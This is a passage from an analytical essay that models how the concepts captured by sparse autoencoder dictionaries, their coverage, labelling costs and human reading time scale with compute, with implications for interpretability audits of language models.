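A series of training runs is enough to test premise 1, and the published scaling laws support it over the sizes they cover.

Testing Premise 2 requires dictionaries of several widths, trained on a network whose concepts researchers already know. The chess and Othello study compared only two widths, and the search for elements and cities in Claude 3 Sonnet covered only concepts with one-word names. According to McDougall and colleagues, measuring how much dictionaries miss and how much this matters in practice is an open problem.

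To test premise 3, researchers would have to pick latents at random, use the explanations to predict what each one does in new text, and do much better than a random baseline. Looking only at the text that activates a latent most strongly can mislead. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that the label "Golden Gate Bridge" fits a well-known Claude latent only when it fires very strongly, and estimates from a graph that this is less than 10% of its activations. A correct label is also only part of an explanation. When Anthropic announced the Claude dictionaries in 2024, it noted that researchers still had to find the circuits, the chains of latents through which the model uses its concepts.

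Testing Premise 4 requires an auditing game in which only the compute used to train the dictionary varies. The same investigators would examine flawed and sound models using dictionaries trained with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute, and their score would be the share of correct verdicts. Nobody has published such an experiment.

The argument can fail even if every premise is true on average, because the particular drop in error from extra compute might come from covering one curved concept more finely.

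### A model based on how often concepts occur

A simple model can still show what shape the curve might have. It is an illustration, not a fit to data, and it skips reconstruction error to go straight from compute to concepts. Rank the subject model's concepts from the most common to the rarest, and suppose that the concept of rank i occurs on a fraction of tokens

pᵢ = A × i^(−s)

where A is a constant and s sets how quickly concepts become rarer. Suppose also that each concept is a single direction and that all are equally strong. Michaud and colleagues show why training would then favour common concepts. A missing concept adds 1 to the loss whenever it occurs, while a captured one adds only the sparsity penalty λ. A latent for concept i therefore lowers the average loss by pᵢ(1 − λ), and the best dictionary of n latents captures the n most common concepts.

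If the autoencoder needs m examples to learn a concept, it must train until the rarest of the n concepts has occurred m times. That takes m/pₙ tokens, which grows as n^s. Compute is proportional to latents times tokens, so

C ∝ n × n^s = n^(1+s), and therefore n ∝ C^(1/(1+s))

With s = 1, compute grows as the square of the number of concepts, so a hundredfold increase in compute captures ten times as many concepts.

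The value s = 1 is Zipf's law, which approximately describes word frequencies in English. The thousandth most common word is about a tenth as common as the hundredth. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) suggests that latents follow Zipf's law for similar reasons. Its experiments limited how many tokens each latent could fire on, and limits that followed Zipf's law beat equal limits by more than 10% in loss recovered.

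Direct measurements vary. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found exponents between 1.00 and 1.20 in three TopK dictionaries, while the slopes that Michaud and colleagues measured in two Gemma Scope dictionaries correspond to s = 0.57 and 0.74. Across this range, a hundredfold increase in compute captures between 8 and 19 times as many concepts. Templeton and colleagues found that as their budget grew, the best number of latents rose somewhat faster than the best number of training steps. In this model, that implies an s slightly below 1, although they were minimising training loss, not counting concepts.

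These measurements describe how often latents fire, which may differ from how often concepts occur. Firing rates also depend on training choices. McDougall and colleagues penalised latents that fire often, and could eliminate all those active on more than 10% of tokens. Among rare latents, the TopK dictionaries' frequencies fell faster than a power law. If concept frequencies also fall this fast, each additional rare concept takes more compute than the model predicts. But the TopK frequencies came from a sample of about 100,000 tokens, which is too small to measure a latent that fires once in a million tokens.

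Real dictionaries also don't have a sharp cutoff at rank n. On artificial data with skewed concept frequencies, Song and colleagues found that dictionaries of 10,000 latents recovered common concepts more reproducibly than rare ones. With 80 or 160 latents, frequency made little difference to reproducibility.

### Three curves from the same dictionary

The number of concepts captured is only one way to define the return. A laboratory might care more about the share of concept occurrences that its dictionary covers, since this determines how much of an ordinary text it can describe. With s = 1 and M concepts in total, that share is

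(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M) ≈ (ln n + 0.58) / (ln M + 0.58)

The return grows with the logarithm of n, and so with the logarithm of compute. But if the laboratory needs one particular concept, the return is zero until the dictionary reaches that concept's rank.

The table assumes a subject model with a billion concepts and a first dictionary that captures a million of them. The last column follows a concept of rank 20 million.

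| Relative compute | Concepts captured | Share of occurrences covered | Rare concept captured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 68% | No |
| 10 | 3.2 million | 73% | No |
| 100 | 10 million | 78% | No |
| 1,000 | 32 million | 84% | Yes |
| 10,000 | 100 million | 89% | Yes |

The first hundredfold increase adds nine million concepts, but these are so rare that together they account for only 11% of occurrences. Measured by the number of concepts, this is a tenfold improvement, but someone using the dictionary to read ordinary transcripts might barely notice the difference.

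The dictionary does not find the rare concept until compute reaches 400 times its starting level. With s = 1, a concept ten times as rare takes a hundred times the compute. The change would be more gradual in practice, since the chance of finding a concept in Claude's dictionaries rose along an S-shaped curve. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* makes a related objection, that it is not clear dictionary learning can find a specific concept that someone names in advance.

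A safety team worried about a particular concept usually doesn't know how rare it is. Suppose the team thinks the concept's frequency rank is equally likely to fall in any tenfold range between one and a billion. With n latents, its chance of having captured the concept is then log₁₀(n)/9, which is 67% for a million latents. Each tenfold increase in compute adds between five and six percentage points. This chance rises as gradually as the share of occurrences, even though any one concept is either captured or not.

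The coverage figures depend heavily on s. With s = 0.65, a million concepts would cover about 9% of occurrences instead of 68%, because rare concepts would make up much more of the total. Coverage would then grow as a power of n and respond more strongly to added compute. We do not know s accurately enough to say what percentage a real dictionary covers.

### How absorption and curved concepts lower the return

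The model assumes that a captured concept's latent fires whenever the concept occurs. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that feature absorption violates their version of this assumption.

Suppose, using invented rates, that absorption removes 10% of a captured concept's occurrences at a million latents, 20% at ten million and 30% at a hundred million. The share of occurrences on which the expected latent fires would then be 61%, rising to 63% and falling to 62%, even though the dictionary captures more concepts at each step. If absorption rose by only 5 percentage points per step, the share would keep rising, to 67% and then 71%.

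So the curve bends down only if absorption grows quickly enough. In benchmarks, absorption gets worse with width in most designs, but nobody has measured its growth across a representative set of concepts. It would probably grow more slowly in nested dictionaries. Someone who also reads the specific latents can recover much of what the general one misses, but this takes more reading.

Curved concepts could reduce the number of concepts captured by taking up latents that might have captured new ones. With s = 1.5, a hundredfold increase in compute would capture 6.3 times as many concepts if each were a single direction. If the error on each concept instead keeps falling as the −0.05 power of the number of latents assigned to it, as in the harmful case Michaud and colleagues describe, the same increase would capture only 4.8 times as many.

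### Labels

The compute in this model trains the autoencoder, but its latents need labels before they can explain anything. Paulo and colleagues estimate that labelling latents with a language model costs $200 per million. Checking those labels by fuzzing would cost about $6,800 per million latents at the price they give.

Checking the labels may cost more than training the dictionary. A million-latent dictionary for Gemma-2-9B takes about 7 × 10²⁰ operations to train. At half the capacity of a chip that can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, that is about 390 chip-hours, or $1,200 at an assumed $3 an hour. Producing the activations would add somewhat to this. Training compute grows as n² when s = 1, while the cost of checking labels grows only as n, so on these assumptions training becomes the larger expense above roughly six million latents.

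Labelling has become much cheaper. In July 2024, EleutherAI, the research group behind this method, put the cost of interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 latents at $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods.

But the labelling model also needs examples of each latent firing, and these are scarce for rare latents. In 10 million tokens of web text, about 30% of the latents in Gemma dictionaries of 131,000 fired 200 times or fewer, compared with about 10% in dictionaries of 16,000. Using text closer to the dictionaries' training data cut the 30% to 15%. The number of tokens needed to find a fixed number of examples for the rarest latent grows as n^s, and the encoder must compute all n latents for each token. The compute for this search therefore grows as n^(1+s), as it does for training.

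In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) avoid the search by training a language model to write a label directly from a latent's direction. Their best version, based on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, produced labels that agreed with existing ones 52% and 56% of the time on two broad test sets. At a late layer, agreement was only about 25%. The existing labels may be wrong, and the test sets included only latents whose existing labels had passed a quality filter, so the method's accuracy on ordinary latents is unknown.

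### Storage and whole models

Researchers usually want to store activations when they train many dictionaries on them. Lieberum and colleagues needed about 100 tebibytes for 8 billion tokens from one location in one layer of Gemma 2 9B, and about 20 pebibytes for the whole Gemma Scope project. They calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than generating them again. However, reading the stored activations can slow training, because training a single dictionary for the 9B model requires reading more than a gibibyte per second.

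In the frequency model with s = 1, a hundredfold increase in compute uses ten times as many tokens, so storage grows tenfold. Storage therefore becomes a smaller share of the total cost as dictionaries grow, although a laboratory may still run out of fast disks before chips.

Covering every layer takes much more compute. Gemma Scope's main release contains more than 400 dictionaries with over 30 million latents in total. According to Lieberum and colleagues, the project used about 15% as much compute as training Gemma 2 9B, not counting the compute used to generate that model's distillation labels. Most layers of the 9B model got dictionaries of only 16,000 and 131,000 latents. Making every dictionary ten times as wide would take 100 times the compute with s = 1, or about 15 times the model's training compute. Even with the slower growth in tokens that OpenAI measured for GPT-4, it would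 take nearly seven times the training compute.

Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, saying that finding a full set of concepts would be "cost-prohibitive" with its methods at the time. Its widest dictionary had about 12 million working latents. If the layer contained a billion concepts, a dictionary for all of them would take about 7,000 times as much compute as that one under this model, before counting any other layer.

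A laboratory with a fixed budget has to choose between studying one layer in depth and covering many layers. If it spreads the compute for one dictionary evenly over 42 layers, each layer gets 1/42 of the compute, so each smaller dictionary finds about 1/6.5 as many concepts as the single large one would. Many of those concepts would also recur across layers.

Dictionaries that span several layers can represent such a concept once, but in a naive implementation their compute grows with the square of the number of layers, because each latent may contribute to many layers. McDougall and colleagues used software that skips inactive latents to make this growth roughly linear, though the number of parameters still grows with the square. They trained dictionaries spanning all layers only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models. For every model, they trained one type of multi-layer dictionary on four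 selected layers.

### Human reading time

EleutherAI describes labelling latents as "an intractable problem of scale" for people. In its comparison, a person labelled 35 latents while language models labelled 350. At one minute per latent, a person would need about 16,700 hours, or eight working years, to check a million labels, and that time grows in proportion to the number of latents.

The amount of work needed to follow the model through one conversation depends on how many latents are active. With 50 active on each token, a 1,000-token transcript has 50,000 activations to interpret at one layer and 2.1 million across 42 layers. A wider dictionary may have more specific labels, but it doesn't change these totals. People can read only a small selection of the activations, so they need a language model to choose it, and they won't see any problem the language model overlooks.

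### When compute stops being the limiting input

Suppose an audit succeeds only if the dictionary captures the relevant concept, the explanation is correct and the investigator draws the right conclusion. If q, e and u are the chances of each step, given that the earlier ones succeeded, the chance of success is

q × e × u

A 10% relative improvement in any of the three raises the result by 10%, so the laboratory should spend its next dollar wherever it brings the largest relative improvement.

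If q is the share of occurrences covered, doubling the training compute for the million-latent dictionary raises q from 67.6% to 69.2%, a relative gain of 2.4%. Raising the accuracy of explanations from 70% to 72% would be worth more, because it is a relative gain of 2.9%. If better labelling could achieve that for the same money, training compute is no longer the limiting input in this example. Some of that money would still buy compute, to run the language models that label and investigate.

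If the laboratory instead wants to catalogue as many concepts as possible, doubling the compute adds 41% more concepts, so it may be reasonable to keep training wider dictionaries for much longer. If it wants to find a single rare concept, doubling the compute could reveal it or make no difference, depending on how close the dictionary already is to capturing it.

The choice of training text can matter more than any of this. Suppose a concept occurs once in 20 million tokens of general text but once in 200,000 tokens of conversations about fraud. Training on those conversations makes the concept 100 times as common, which with s = 1 cuts the compute needed to capture it by a factor of about 10,000. A laboratory that suspects fraud should therefore change the text before it widens the dictionary. Choosing text this way requires some idea of what to look for.
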